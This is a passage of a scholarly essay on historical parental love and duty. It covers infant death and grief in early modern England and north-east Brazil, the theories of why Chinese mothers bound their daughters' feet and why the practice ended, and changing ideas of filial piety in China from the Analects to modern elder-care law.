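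The diaries Pollock used were written mostly by people from the middle and upper ranks of society, many of them devout Protestants. Few date from the sixteenth century, and women wrote fewer of the early ones than men did. A parent may have written nothing about a death because they felt little or because they were too upset to write, and the diary doesn't show which. The people in Europe whose lives were closest to Lordes's, such as servants who gave birth alone and women who gave up babies to a foundling hospital, left almost no diaries.

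This bias weakens Pollock's case against Stone less than it would weaken a case against Scheper-Hughes, because Stone's claim covered the propertied classes too, and he thought they changed first. If literate families already grieved for their children around 1600, the change he described did not happen where he said it began. The dates are also a problem for Stone. Infant mortality in England as a whole stayed high until about 1900, two centuries after affection supposedly began to grow, so better infant survival can hardly have started that growth.

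Pollock's diaries don't settle the question for the very poor. English babies also faced a lower risk of death than those born in Timbaúba in 1965, when Lordes was a teenager with her first children. During most of the period Pollock studied, between 140 and 200 of every 1,000 English babies died in their first year, which is around half the town's rate in 1965 and close to its rate in 1987.

### Feeling, display and duty

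The two sides now largely agree about public displays of grief. Both say that poor mothers in north-east Brazil had strong reasons not to cry in public for a baby, and they describe those reasons in nearly the same terms. It is much less certain what mothers felt for a sickly baby in its first weeks. Their feelings probably varied a great deal, as Rebhun suggested in her comment on the 2015 article. A woman pregnant by a man she loves is in a different position from a pregnant teenager whose family has thrown her out. There may be no single answer to whether the region's mothers loved their newborns.

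Much of the dispute is about what a mother ought to do for a baby who is likely to die. Elenice, one of the mothers in Ceará, had twin girls who fell ill at two months old. After the first died in hospital, amid what Elenice remembered as chaos and fear, she took the second home. She knew she could not treat the child better than the doctors could. She held the baby and made her comfortable until she died. Women there called this a good death and considered a death among strangers the worst kind. A health worker who saw only a mother removing a sick baby from hospital would have recorded a refusal of treatment, and might have grouped Elenice with the women who let their babies die.

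The crèche workers who told Scheper-Hughes that it was wrong to fight with death may have meant something similar. They were stating a duty that many people accept toward old people who are dying. They applied it to Zezinho, who turned out not to be dying, so their mistake was at least partly about the facts. Other local beliefs make letting go easier to understand. When Scheper-Hughes asked an older woman named Doralice why people compared infants to birds, Doralice answered that a baby is not yet strongly attached to life, so living or dying makes no real difference to it. Someone who believed this, and also that the baby would go straight to heaven, could let it die and still wish it well.

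The same Doralice often went into poor households to rescue babies at risk. Women on the Alto who did this customarily told the mother to hand over the child because it would never escape death in her house. Mayblin found that north-easterners themselves gossip and have moral arguments about neglectful mothers. These facts are the strongest evidence for a shared value. People on the Alto thought a mother owed her baby care, they noticed when she failed, and some of them stepped in. Their disagreement with Scheper-Hughes in 1966 was about when that obligation ends.

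Rosália's answer is the hardest to explain by belief, because she knew that treatment could save a baby with child sickness and still thought that a damaged child should not have it. Part of her reason was surely circumstance, since a disabled child on the Alto had no therapist, school or pension, and would take food from brothers and sisters. It is impossible to know whether she would have decided differently in a rich country, but doctors and parents there face a version of the same choice. Einarsdóttir points out that staff in neonatal intensive care also consider an infant's vitality when deciding whether to continue treatment. Their threshold is very different, and they have far better information and far more to offer the child, but they don't usually conclude that parents who agree to stop treatment have failed to love their child.

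## Footbinding as an act of maternal care

Chinese mothers who practised footbinding wrapped a young girl's feet so tightly that they could not grow to their natural shape, and many girls were left lame. These mothers actively harmed healthy daughters, unlike the mothers in the Brazilian dispute, who did little for a sick baby. They commonly said that they did it for the girl's good. If they were right about their own motives, parental love is compatible with very harsh treatment of a child, and it matters exactly what that love consisted of.

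According to Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the custom appeared under the Song dynasty (960–1279), probably among court dancers. It spread to the provinces and to the poor. The Manchu emperors tried to abolish it in 1665 and failed, and by 1835 between 50 and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates estimate in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that nearly 200 million women lived with bound feet in the nineteenth century, though they admit that any such figure involves a lot of guesswork.

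### What mothers did and how they explained it

A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and wound a long cloth around the foot to hold it there day and night. *Distorting Nature*, a report from 1883, gives details from an American missionary in Swatow. The bandage was two yards long in the first year and five yards after that. After a month the foot was soaked in hot water, and dead skin came off with the cloth. Ulcers were common, and sometimes a piece of the sole or a toe or two dropped off.

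In the most severe form, the arch eventually broke and the foot could never recover. A milder form, which villagers called "cucumber" feet, folded the toes under but left the arch whole, so a woman could later let her feet out, though this was painful too. Mackie repeats an estimate that perhaps 10% of girls died from the treatment. Interviews with old women cannot test this figure, because they exclude the girls who died. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018), by Melissa Brown and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips, gives better evidence on injury, drawn from interviews with women in 12 inland provinces. About 24% of the women with bound feet said their feet had become infected, and about 87% said their mothers had done the binding.

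One of the women Bossen and Gates interviewed, whom they call Lovely Flower, was seven when her mother took her into the buckwheat fields in Shaanxi and bound her feet. When she cried, her mother hit her. Her mother told her that her feet were too big, no one would want her, and she would never find a mother-in-law. Then her mother made her walk home and sit down to spin.

Popular sayings presented footbinding as a form of love. According to one from the Ming dynasty, parents who care for a son are strict about his studies, and parents who care for a daughter are strict about her footbinding. According to another, a mother cannot love both her daughter and her daughter's feet. The Chinese word *teng* can mean either to hurt or to love dearly, and C. Fred Blake, in *Foot-Binding in Neo-Confucian China and the Appropriation of Female Labor* (1994), observed that it lets a speaker combine the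 two meanings. He interpreted footbinding as an ordeal through which mothers taught their daughters how to succeed in a world made by men. The word alone is weak evidence for this, since people also use *teng* of a grandmother who spoils a child, but the sayings are better evidence because they link care to footbinding specifically.

Many daughters did not accept the explanation, at least when they looked back. In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues report that of 3,302 women in Sichuan who had experienced binding, 44% said they had resisted, 20% said they had agreed, and the rest said they did not know. The women answered in old age, after the state had treated binding as shameful for decades, so some may have remembered more resistance than they offered. But their answers fit the stories of girls who loosened their bandages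 under the bedcovers at night. One woman, Ms Xu, fought her mother for nine years. Her father beat her mother for crippling Xu, but her mother persisted until Xu was fifteen, then said she wouldn't bother about her any more.

### Marriage as a trap for families

In Mackie's explanation, footbinding began in the imperial palace, where an emperor with thousands of women wanted to be sure that their children were his, and women who could barely walk were easier to guard. Families who hoped to place a daughter in a higher-ranking household copied the practice, lower-ranking families copied them, and eventually bound feet became a condition of a proper marriage even among people with no concubines to guard. By then, Mackie argues, nearly everyone would have been better off without footbinding.

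To explain why they carried on, Mackie borrows a model from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied choices that work only if other people make matching ones, such as which side of the road to drive on. Here, a family with a daughter decides whether to bind her feet, and a family with a son decides what kind of bride to look for. In this table, the first number in each pair is the payoff to the daughter's family and the second is the payoff to the son's. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, not their size.

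| | Son's family seeks natural feet | Son's family seeks bound feet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daughter's family leaves feet natural | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Daughter's family binds | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two choices match, the children marry. A match with natural feet is worth more to both families because the bride is healthier, can do more work and is likely to live longer. If the choices don't match, there is no marriage, which Mackie assumes is the worst outcome for both. If everyone binds, a mother who leaves her daughter's feet natural sees her payoff drop from 1 to 0. The payoff also drops to 0 for a son's family that starts looking for a bride with natural feet, because there are none to find. Both families would prefer the top left-hand box, but neither can reach it by changing only its own choice.

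The same thing happens with many families. Suppose there are 100 other families in the marriage market, *x* of them have given up binding, and binding is worth *x*/2 to a family while natural feet are worth *x* − 30. (Mackie draws these as curves without numbers, so these figures are only an illustration.) Natural feet gain value as *x* rises because there are more families to marry into, and binding gains a little because small feet stand out more when they are rare. When *x* is 0, a family gets 0 from binding and −30 from stopping, so nobody stops. Once *x* passes 30, the families that have stopped are better off than they were when everyone bound. But until *x* passes 60, any one of them could do better still by going back to binding. Above 60, natural feet are the better choice for every family, and binding dies out without further intervention.

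Mackie thinks reformers solved this problem without knowing the theory. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons guaranteed the daughters some husbands, and because members pledged in public, a family that broke the pledge lost honour. Later societies also publicised the harm of binding and told people that no other country bound feet. If this lowered the value of binding by 20, to *x*/2 − 20, the tipping point would fall from 60 families to 20, and a pledge group of about 30 would be large enough to change the whole market. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

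If Mackie is right, a mother who bound her daughter's feet could have agreed with a modern parent that healthy feet were better, that pain was bad, and that her daughter's security mattered most. The difference lay in her circumstances, where other families' expectations played the role that the Arctic winter plays in Rachels's argument. The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought binding useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly. Mackie's clearest evidence, however, is about female genital cutting, which he explains in the same way. In a small survey of Somali students in 1980, 60% of the women wanted to abolish cutting, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. Nobody asked Chinese mothers similar questions while binding was still universal.

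Women's actual marriages are a problem for the theory. Of the 7,314 rural women in the 2012 study, 99% married, although only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. The researchers compared women whose feet were still bound at marriage with those whose feet were not, using only age groups in which most girls had had their feet bound. Outside Sichuan, they found little sign that women with bound feet were more likely to marry into families with more land, a house or a draft animal. Men outnumbered marriageable women by perhaps 15 to 20%, so even a girl with large feet had suitors.

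Mackie could reply that his model describes the nineteenth century, when a girl with natural feet might have had no respectable suitors, and that these women married after the custom had begun to weaken. That is a fair answer for 1850, but it does not explain why some mothers were still binding their daughters' feet in the 1930s, when they could see girls with natural feet marrying just as well. Either those mothers still believed that a girl needed bound feet to marry well, which was no longer true, or they had another reason.

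### Keeping girls at the spinning wheel

Bossen and Gates think the other reason was work. They interviewed about 1,800 elderly women across the North China Plain, the northwest and the southwest, and concluded that binding made young girls sit still and use their hands. In their statistical analysis, girls who did handwork for income were significantly more likely to have bound feet than girls who did not. Spinning and weaving brought cash or food into poor households, but a girl of seven would rather run about. When factories began to supply cheap thread and cloth, home spinning lost its value, so mothers no longer had this reason to bind. This accounts well for the uneven decline, since factory goods first reached villages near a railway or a dredged river.

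The estimated effect is modest. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips estimated that girls who made goods for sale or wages were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet in the 11 provinces outside Sichuan, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. The result for the 11 provinces narrowly lost statistical significance when they checked it by resampling their data. Whether a girl's mother had bound feet was a better predictor. Girls with bound feet also spun about as much per day as other girls. This refutes the old belief that binding made them idle, but it is also some evidence against the theory that binding kept them working harder. John Shepherd, in *Footbinding as Fashion* (2018), found no link between footbinding and handicrafts in Hebei.

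Both work and marriage could have influenced whether families bound their daughters' feet. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, argue from archival evidence that binding became more attractive when men had more chance of rising in society, because families then competed harder for good husbands. They also argue that it was less attractive where families would lose more of women's labour. The women's own accounts fit this. One said her mother never bound her feet because the family needed her to plant crops.

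If labour was the main motive for footbinding, it is harder to see the practice as care for the daughter. The news article *China and Foot-binding* quotes Bossen as saying that women who bound their daughters' feet "had their own interests" in controlling the girls' work. A Ms Wang of Hubei, born in 1926, believed that as a girl she had been a major source of her family's cash, perhaps the main one. Her relatives did not marry her off until she was 24, about six years later than usual, and then to a much poorer family. She still resented this at 83. War and revolution may have caused the delay, but her family may just have been reluctant to lose a good spinner.

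Yet in a poor household the family's interest and the girl's often overlapped. Wang entered her marriage with more than 100 items of clothing and enough money of her own to build a house. Ms Xu, the girl who fought her mother for nine years, lost her husband to the army and both her children to early deaths, and she supported herself by spinning. A mother who taught her daughter to spin benefited from the girl's work, but she also gave her a way to earn a living. This does not explain why mothers bound their daughters' feet, since girls with natural feet learned to spin too.

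### Honour and shame

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah pointed out in *The Honor Code* (2010) that the arguments against footbinding were familiar long before it ended, and asked why they suddenly began to work. He argued that binding stopped bringing honour and started to bring shame as educated Chinese men began to see their country as foreigners saw it. The reformer Kang Youwei and his allies persuaded the emperor to ban binding in 1898, arguing that it shamed China before the West and weakened the country in competition with other nations. Binding remained a source of shame after the ban lapsed.

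Appiah treats the end of footbinding as a moral revolution, which he defines as a large change in a small time, alongside the end of duelling and of Atlantic slavery. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues report in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (2022) that he thinks people who have lived through such a change look back and ask "What were we thinking?" Other philosophers they survey say moral revolutions are often slow. Klenk and colleagues suggest both sides may be right, because critics can spend generations undermining a custom before people quickly abandon it.

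Appiah's account weakens the case that constant maternal love lay behind the change. If one family bound its daughter's feet in 1850 to be respectable and another refused to in 1910 for the same reason, the value they shared was their standing in other people's eyes. The second family need not have cared more about the girl's pain than the first did. Appiah thinks that honour can move people to act on moral arguments they have already heard, so some of these families may also have cared about the pain. But Kang's argument to the emperor was at least as much about China's reputation and strength as about girls.

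The honour explanation works best for educated families in coastal cities. Gates's rural informants almost never remembered a campaign against binding. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips analysed interviews from 11 provinces and found that girls who had heard of a government ban were no less likely to have had their feet bound. This evidence is indirect because parents made the decision and may have known more than their daughters. Villagers also had their own ideas of honour. They mocked big feet, and some said that only a bride with bound feet could ride to her wedding in a sedan chair. When interviewers asked why people bound feet, women most often answered that it was the custom or that everyone did it. A change in what neighbours mocked could have ended binding even in a village that had never heard of Kang Youwei.

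### What a quick end can show

The most famous figures come from Ting Hsien, now Ding County, a conservative rural area about 125 miles south of Beijing. The sociologist Sidney Gamble published them in 1943. Mackie reports that 99% of females there had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. These must be years of birth, because broken arches could not be undone and most of the young women of 1899 were still alive in 1919, but Mackie writes as if the whole population had changed in 30 years. On this reading, almost every girl born in 1899 had her feet bound, probably by about 1907, and mothers had stopped altogether by the time girls born in 1919 reached the same age. Even so, a custom that had lasted for centuries ended there in less than 20 years.

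The timing differed elsewhere. In three Sichuan counties, binding became more common among girls born in 1910–14 than among those born just before. In Luliang, in Yunnan, more than 80% of girls born as late as 1940–44 had their feet bound, and in some Yunnan villages new bindings continued into the 1950s. In Taiwan, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, according to the blog post *what led to the demise of foot binding*. A fall that steep among adults means that many women took their bandages off. Taiwan's Japanese colonial government had ordered them to do so in 1915.

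The speed with which footbinding ended in Ting Hsien does little to show whether mothers had bound their daughters' feet out of love. Parents' love for their daughters plausibly did not change between 1907 and 1925, but it was expressed first by binding and then by not binding only if love was the motive for binding in the first place. If mothers bound for the sake of the spinning, cheap thread would have ended the custom just as quickly. So would soldiers and fines, although in inland villages many women unbound their feet only until the inspectors had gone.

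In most regions, about 70% of the women who married by 1949 had had their feet bound at some point, but only about a third of those still had bound feet at their wedding. Some families let their daughters unbind because they were in pain, and one father did so for that reason alone. One would expect this of parents who cared about the pain and bound only under pressure. But other families allowed unbinding because they needed a worker in the fields.

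Mackie cites a survey of city dwellers to argue that modernisation of the Chinese family did not cause footbinding to end. Parents had still chosen the spouse for 54% of those who married between 1900 and 1938, although binding had largely ended in the cities by 1912. Many parents who did not bind their daughters' feet therefore still thought that a girl's future depended on a marriage they would arrange for her. This supports the view that, at least in the cities, the means changed before the older idea of a good life for a daughter did.

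Two findings would count against continuity. If mothers kept binding their daughters' feet after they knew that girls with natural feet could marry well and had no handwork to do, they must have wanted bound feet for some other reason. If mothers stopped only when the handwork disappeared, and took no interest in their daughters' health or prospects before or after, it would be hard to call their motive care. The village interviews contain hints of both but cannot settle either, because they mostly record what daughters thought, and few of the mothers were alive by the time of the interviews.

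### Wanting a child's good and knowing what it is

Concern for a child means wanting her life to go well for her own sake, but it does not determine what a good life for her would be. Two equally devoted mothers can disagree completely about that. It is also possible for two people to agree about what would be good for a girl when only one of them cares whether she gets it.

Ms Xu's parents disagreed in the first way. Her mother and grandmother bound her feet because they feared she would find no husband, while her father thought they were crippling her. They all knew the same facts about her feet. Perhaps they only made different guesses about her marriage prospects, in which case Xu proved her father right when she married her cousin despite her natural feet. But perhaps her father would have wanted her to walk freely even if it made her marriage somewhat worse, and her mother would not.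 Then they had different ideas of what was good for her, even though both were acting for her sake. Ms Wang's family illustrates the other possibility. Her relatives presumably knew that a girl should not marry into poverty, but they arranged for her to do so anyway.

This distinction clarifies what a modern parent might share with a mother who bound feet. If Mackie describes the mother accurately, both parents care about their daughters and largely agree on what a good life is, but they disagree about what a girl has to go through to get it. Some of their other differences also come from mistakes of fact. Many people believed that binding was good for a girl's health and fertility, and a mother who learned otherwise might have stopped. But if Blake is right, some mothers thought the ordeal itself was good for a girl because it taught her to endure what a woman had to endure. Some also valued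 the seclusion that came with it. A modern parent who wants a daughter to be free to leave home shares such a mother's concern but disagrees with her about what it should aim at. In the terms used earlier for Labrador, they give care for a daughter different moral content.

The families who joined the pledge societies provide the closest thing to a direct test of Mackie's and Blake's accounts. They gave up binding once they had some assurance that their daughters would find husbands, as we would expect if Mackie is right about the mothers, but not if Blake is. But these families volunteered, so we can infer little from them about the mothers who didn't join.

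### Does it hurt less if everyone calls it love?

A defender of harsh customs might argue that they do less harm when children understand them as care. Footbinding broke the arch of a girl's foot however she understood it, but seeing it as care might have reduced the psychological harm. No one can test this now. Psychologists have tested a similar claim about physical punishment, which many parents also regard as a duty of love.

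*Physical Discipline and Children's Adjustment* (2005), by the psychologist Jennifer Lansford and colleagues, reports interviews with 336 pairs of mothers and children in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. The researchers asked how often the mothers used physical discipline, how common it seemed to be among other families, and how aggressive or anxious the children were. Where people saw physical discipline as normal, its link with aggression and anxiety was weaker, but in all six countries, children whose mothers used it more often still tended to be more aggressive and anxious.

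The sample is small for six countries, and mothers may hit children more because the children are already aggressive. People can also think a punishment is normal without thinking it is loving. In 2010, Elizabeth Gershoff and colleagues compared 11 kinds of discipline among 292 mothers and children in the same six countries. Physical punishment was again associated with more aggression and anxiety, and children's beliefs about what was normal made a difference in only some comparisons.

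A later study by Lansford and colleagues, *Corporal Punishment, Maternal Warmth, and Child Adjustment* (2014), addresses the question about love more directly. They followed 1,196 children in eight countries for two years, starting when the children were between seven and ten, and also measured how warm their mothers were. Physical punishment predicted increases in anxiety and aggression, and warmth predicted decreases, although the pattern varied between countries. Warmth did not reliably cancel out the harm. In some countries, anxiety rose over time among children whose mothers were both very warm and quick to hit. The study doesn't show why, but a child may find it harder to make sense of being hit by someone who is otherwise kind.

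## Duty to parents in China, from mourning rites to paid care

Xiao, usually translated as filial piety, is the Chinese term for what children owe their parents. It has included feeding and nursing them in old age, mourning them when they die, making offerings to them afterwards and, in most periods, obeying them. A girl owed xiao to the mother who bound her feet, so she had little standing to refuse.

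Most of the Chinese practices that expressed duty to parents have changed. Sons no longer withdraw from society for years when a parent dies, and some families pay strangers to look after elderly relatives. Chinese writers have argued about such changes for more than two thousand years, and their criteria are a starting point for judging whether the underlying value has survived.

### Reverence, thrift and grief in the *Analects*

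The best-known criteria come from the *Analects*, a collection of short passages about Confucius (551–479 BC) and his disciples. Eno (2015) explains in *The Analects of Confucius* that many people compiled it over two or three centuries, and that modern scholars doubt that much of it records what Confucius said. "Confucius" below therefore means the teacher the book portrays. When he discusses filial duty, he means the duty of sons.

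In passage 2.7, when a disciple asks about xiao, Confucius complains that people now take it to mean only being able to care for their parents. "But even hounds and horses can require care," he says, and without reverence he sees no difference between caring for parents and caring for animals. In the next passage he adds that xiao doesn't mean just doing the heavy chores and serving one's elders first, and that the hard part is the expression on one's face. By this criterion, a new way of looking after parents abandons xiao if it keeps them fed but loses the reverence, while a change in who cooks the food might not matter. Reverence is hard to observe, however, partly because people can easily fake a dutiful expression.

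Passage 9.3 of the Analects is about li, the body of ritual that governed everything from sacrifices to daily manners. Ritual required a ceremonial cap of hemp, but people had begun to wear plain silk, which was cheaper because the hemp had to be woven so finely. Confucius accepted this change because it was thrifty. People were also supposed to bow at the foot of the steps before going up to the hall, but they had begun to bow at the top. He thought this arrogant and went on bowing below. So a change is acceptable if it only saves money, but not if it makes a gesture less respectful.

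Confucius did not always accept thrift as a reason to change a rite. When his disciple Zigong wanted to stop offering a lamb at the monthly new-moon ceremony, Confucius answered, "you begrudge the lamb, I begrudge the li." On the usual reading, the rulers of Lu, his home state, had already stopped attending, and the lamb was all that remained of the ceremony. Zigong would have removed it without putting anything in its place, whereas people who gave up the hemp cap wore a silk one instead.

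The bow shows a weakness in this criterion. The people who bowed at the top of the steps may not have felt arrogant. Once everyone bowed there, the gesture presumably became an ordinary sign of respect, as a handshake is where people used to kneel. Confucius assumes that the position of the bow kept its old meaning after the custom changed. A critic of nursing homes makes the same assumption in saying that sending a parent away is disrespectful, whatever the family thinks.

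Mourning is the hardest case. Custom required a man whose parent had died to give up ordinary pleasures and public life for three years (in practice, 27 months). In *Analects* 17.21, the disciple Zai Wo proposes one year instead. He argues that ritual and music will decay if a gentleman neglects them for three years, and that new grain replaces the old within one. Instead of answering these arguments, Confucius asks whether Zai Wo would feel comfortable eating rice and wearing brocade, and Zai Wo says that he would. "If you would be comfortable, do it," Confucius replies, adding that a gentleman in mourning takes no pleasure in such things. After Zai Wo leaves, Confucius says that Zai Wo lacks *ren*, or humaneness. A child spends three years in its parents' arms, he says, and surely Zai Wo received three years of love from his.

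The two reasons Confucius gives can conflict. If mourning should last as long as the grief does, a son who grieves terribly for six months and then recovers has done enough. If mourning is a return for the care he received as an infant, he must mourn for another 21 months. Eno considers these reasons among the less cogent in the book. He also points out that Confucius calls the custom common to the whole world, though it was clearly distinctive of Zhou dynasty culture.

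Readers disagree about whether Confucius meant it when he told Zai Wo to go ahead with a shorter mourning. He might have been sarcastic, or have given up on a disciple whom he elsewhere compares to rotten wood. Choo (2019), in *Telling Others to Do What You Believe Is Morally Wrong*, argues that he was sincere. On this reading, Zai Wo could not mourn for three years in the right spirit, because nobody can summon grief at will, and the next best thing was to perform well the other rituals that he did care about. Confucius often fitted his advice to the disciple. Choo rejects sarcasm because the disciples would have recorded the tone. This argument is weak, since people often report a sarcastic remark by simply quoting it. But the sincere reading fits passage 3.4, where Confucius says that grief is a better guide at a funeral than the rules. If the sincere reading is right, Confucius preferred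 a short mourning done honestly to three years of going through the motions, but still thought that Zai Wo's comfort revealed a fault in him.

The *Classic of Filial Piety*, another early Confucian text, treats the three years as a limit for a son who would otherwise grieve longer, whereas Zai Wo objected to them as a demand for more grief than he had. In the Chinese Text Project's *Filial Piety in Mourning for Parents*, a translation of the chapter on grief, mourning stops at three years "to show the people that it must have an end". Mourners may eat after three days, so that the dead do not injure the living.

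A Chinese regulation of 1980 gives workers in state enterprises one to three days off when a parent dies. The length of this leave is a poor measure of their grief. If the right standard is the one in Confucius's question, a man who goes back to work on the fourth day but can't enjoy his food for a year is a filial son. But if mourning is a debt owed to parents, almost everyone now fails to meet it.

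### A son in a pit

Most families learned about xiao from harsher material than these passages, which make it look fairly gentle. *The 24 Filial Exemplars* (Guō, 2009), an online edition of a popular story collection, describes the collection as the main folk explanation of xiao for generations. The stories were never part of the Confucian canon, and Chinese intellectuals have mostly scorned them. But nearly every bookshop stocked them until the Communist government tried to suppress them, and new editions appeared again in the 1980s and 1990s.

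One of the stories, *He Buried His Son for His Mother* (2009), is about Guo Ju, a poor man who lived under the Han dynasty. His mother sometimes shared her food with his three-year-old son. Guo Ju told his wife that they could not provide for his mother while the boy was eating her food, and proposed burying him. He had dug three feet down when he struck a cauldron of gold, with an inscription forbidding anyone to take it from him. In the accompanying verse, the gold is a gift from heaven.

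Like Arfeq, the Netsilik hunter who left his mother-in-law out on the ice so that his children could eat, Guo Ju was too poor to provide for everyone, but he made the opposite choice. Scarcity doesn't explain whom each man chose, so they seem to have really ranked parents and children differently. But Arfeq was a real man and Guo Ju is a character in a story, and because Guo Ju finds gold, the storyteller never has to defend a child's death. The story also fits badly with the *Analects*. Guo Ju's mother was giving the boy her food because she wanted him to have it, and a son attentive to her feelings would have noticed that.

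The writer Lu Xun (1881–1936) owned a picture-book version as a child and described it in a 1926 essay in his memoir *朝花夕拾* (Lu, 2008), known in English as *Dawn Blossoms Plucked at Dusk*. He had thought that being filial meant obeying his parents and, when he grew up, feeding them well. The book made him despair of ever being filial. One model son lay on a frozen river to get a carp for his parent, but in Lu Xun's home town, where winters were mild, the ice would have broken under a small boy. The story of Guo Ju frightened him more. In the picture, the little boy laughs in his mother's arms, holding a toy drum, while his father digs the hole to bury him in.

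Lu knew that his family was getting poorer, and he often heard his parents worry about rice and firewood. He reasoned that if his father decided to imitate Guo Ju, Lu would be the one buried. The book was meant to teach reverence for the old, but it made him dread the sight of his grandmother's white hair, and some trace of the feeling that she threatened his life lasted until she died.

Lu was not quite right when he wrote, as an adult, that nobody really practised these things. According to the official history of the Ming dynasty, a man named Jiang Bo'er killed his three-year-old son in 1394 to keep a vow he had made for his mother's recovery. The emperor was furious and had him flogged and exiled. So at least one person thought xiao demanded such an act, and the emperor told him he had misunderstood it.

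Lu also argued that moralists had made the stories worse over time. In an older version, Guo Ju was a rich man who had given everything to his brothers. Another exemplar, the elderly Lao Laizi, slipped by accident in an older version while carrying water, and cried like a baby so that his parents would not worry. In the later version he falls on purpose to amuse them. Lu complained that people who mistook unnatural behaviour for morality had slandered the ancients and corrupted their descendants.

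On this evidence, Lu Xun was attacking a corrupted xiao in the name of something older and more humane. Sun (2024), in *Between the Ancient and the Modern*, finds the same pattern in his earlier essay "How Shall We Be Fathers Now", which criticised the traditional ethic of fathers and sons as authoritarian and self-interested and put love in its place. Sun reads this as a return to the natural side of the relationship, against rituals that had grown rigid since the Ming and Qing dynasties. But Lu Xun went beyond a return when he denied that parents do their children a favour by producing them. Without that favour, children do not owe the kind of debt that Confucius held against Zai Wo. Lu Xun wanted parents to love their children, and love to run mainly towards the young. He kept the affection between parents and children, changed the reason for acting on it, and reversed the priority of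 parents over children by which Guo Ju was prepared to bury his son.

### Affection and obedience

Psychologists have tried to measure the two sides of xiao separately. In the dual filial piety model, developed by Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford, reciprocal filial piety is care for parents out of affection and gratitude, and authoritarian filial piety is obedience to them because of their position in the family. The usual questionnaire has eight items for each, and a person can score high on both or on neither. The reciprocal items include gratitude for being raised and attention to parents' health. The authoritarian items include giving up one's aspirations to meet parents' expectations and having at least one son to carry on the family name.

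In *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*, Bedford and Yeh (2019) connect the two kinds to different periods. Before 221 BC, they argue, Chinese thinkers stressed mutual affection between parent and child. From the Han dynasty onwards the emphasis moved to submission, partly because a father's absolute authority was a useful model for the emperor's. This division is a little too neat, since Confucius sums up xiao in *Analects* 2.5 as "Never disobey". He then explains that he means serving, burying and sacrificing to one's parents as ritual requires, which isn't the same as doing whatever they say.

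The model helps explain an old dispute about whether filial piety is dying out. David Ho, who developed one of the first filial piety scales in the 1970s, found filial attitudes most common among people with little education and low social status, and concluded that these attitudes might be fading as societies modernised. Other researchers found that filial values were holding up well and were associated with warmth and close family ties. Bedford and Yeh argue that the two groups were measuring different parts of the same concept. In later research, authoritarian scores were higher among men and less educated people, and were associated with anxiety and depression. Reciprocal scores were higher among women and better-educated people, and were associated with greater life satisfaction.

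Chinese societies have become much better educated, so obedience may well be in decline while affection is not. But comparing people with more and less schooling at one time cannot establish a change over time. Researchers would need to ask successive generations the same questions at the same age.

The reciprocal half also raises the problem of broad and narrow descriptions. *Applying the dual filial piety model in the United States* compared Asian Americans and Caucasian Americans in a sample of 276 people. The groups differed in authoritarian filial piety but not in reciprocal filial piety. The researchers suggest that narrow, specifically Asian definitions had exaggerated the differences between cultures. That may be right, but an item about caring for one's parents' wellbeing may also be so general that almost anyone would agree with it. We would then learn little from the result about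 whether the two groups would do the same things for a sick father. A sample of that size could also miss a modest difference, and living in the same country may have made the groups more alike.

The distinction is most useful where the same act could have either motive. According to official statistics, about 180 million rural Chinese were working outside their home townships in 2024. A son in Shenzhen who sends his mother money every month may do it because he misses her, or because people in the village would gossip if he stopped. According to Bedford and Yeh, both kinds of filial piety increase support for parents, but the authoritarian kind does so by ensuring that children meet minimum expectations, and it is only weakly associated with emotional support. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher would have to look at what accompanies the money, such as whether the son calls when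 no call is expected and whether he knows that his mother has a bad knee. Confucius drew a similar distinction between feeding a parent and feeding a dog.

### Paying for care

In the early decades of the People's Republic, welfare homes in Chinese cities mainly took in people with no family, no income and no ability to work. Neighbours who heard that an old man had gone into a home would assume he was childless or his children had abandoned him. Homes now also take paying residents who have children, but living in one is still the exception. Officials commonly plan for about 90% of old people to be cared for at home, 7% to rely on community services and 3% to live in institutions.

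Public opinion in China still favours family care for the elderly. *Family policy from a global perspective*, published in 2025, used World Values Survey data from 89 countries, though not all of them had data on care of the elderly. Views on who is responsible for elderly relatives varied widely. New Zealand and Australia had moved furthest from leaving this care to the family, while China was among the countries with a strong emphasis on support between generations. The newest surveys date from 2017 to 2021, and the data do not show whether values change first and public services follow, or the reverse. A Chinese respondent who says that children should look after their parents may be expressing xiao, or may know of no decent alternative.

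Chinese law has moved towards Confucius's view in passage 2.7 that supporting parents financially is not enough. The revised Law on the Protection of the Rights and Interests of the Elderly, in force since July 2013, requires families to attend to old people's emotional needs as well as their material ones, and says that relatives who live apart should visit or get in touch often. On the day it took effect, a court in Wuxi, near Shanghai, ordered a woman to visit her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months. But a court can order only the visit. If the daughter came because she had to and sat in silence, her mother would have some company, but Confucius would still have objected to the daughter's manner.

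Sons had always delegated the personal care of their parents. Bedford and Yeh report that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries most old people in Chinese communities lived with a married child, usually a son, and that a daughter's main responsibility passed to her husband's parents when she married. Much of the washing and feeding that counted as a son's xiao was therefore done by his wife. If he met his duty in that way, delegation alone can't be what is wrong with a nursing home. A defender of the old arrangement could reply that a daughter-in-law belonged to the household and owed the care herself, whereas a paid carer goes home at the end of a shift. That difference is real, but it concerns the carer's obligations more than the son's.

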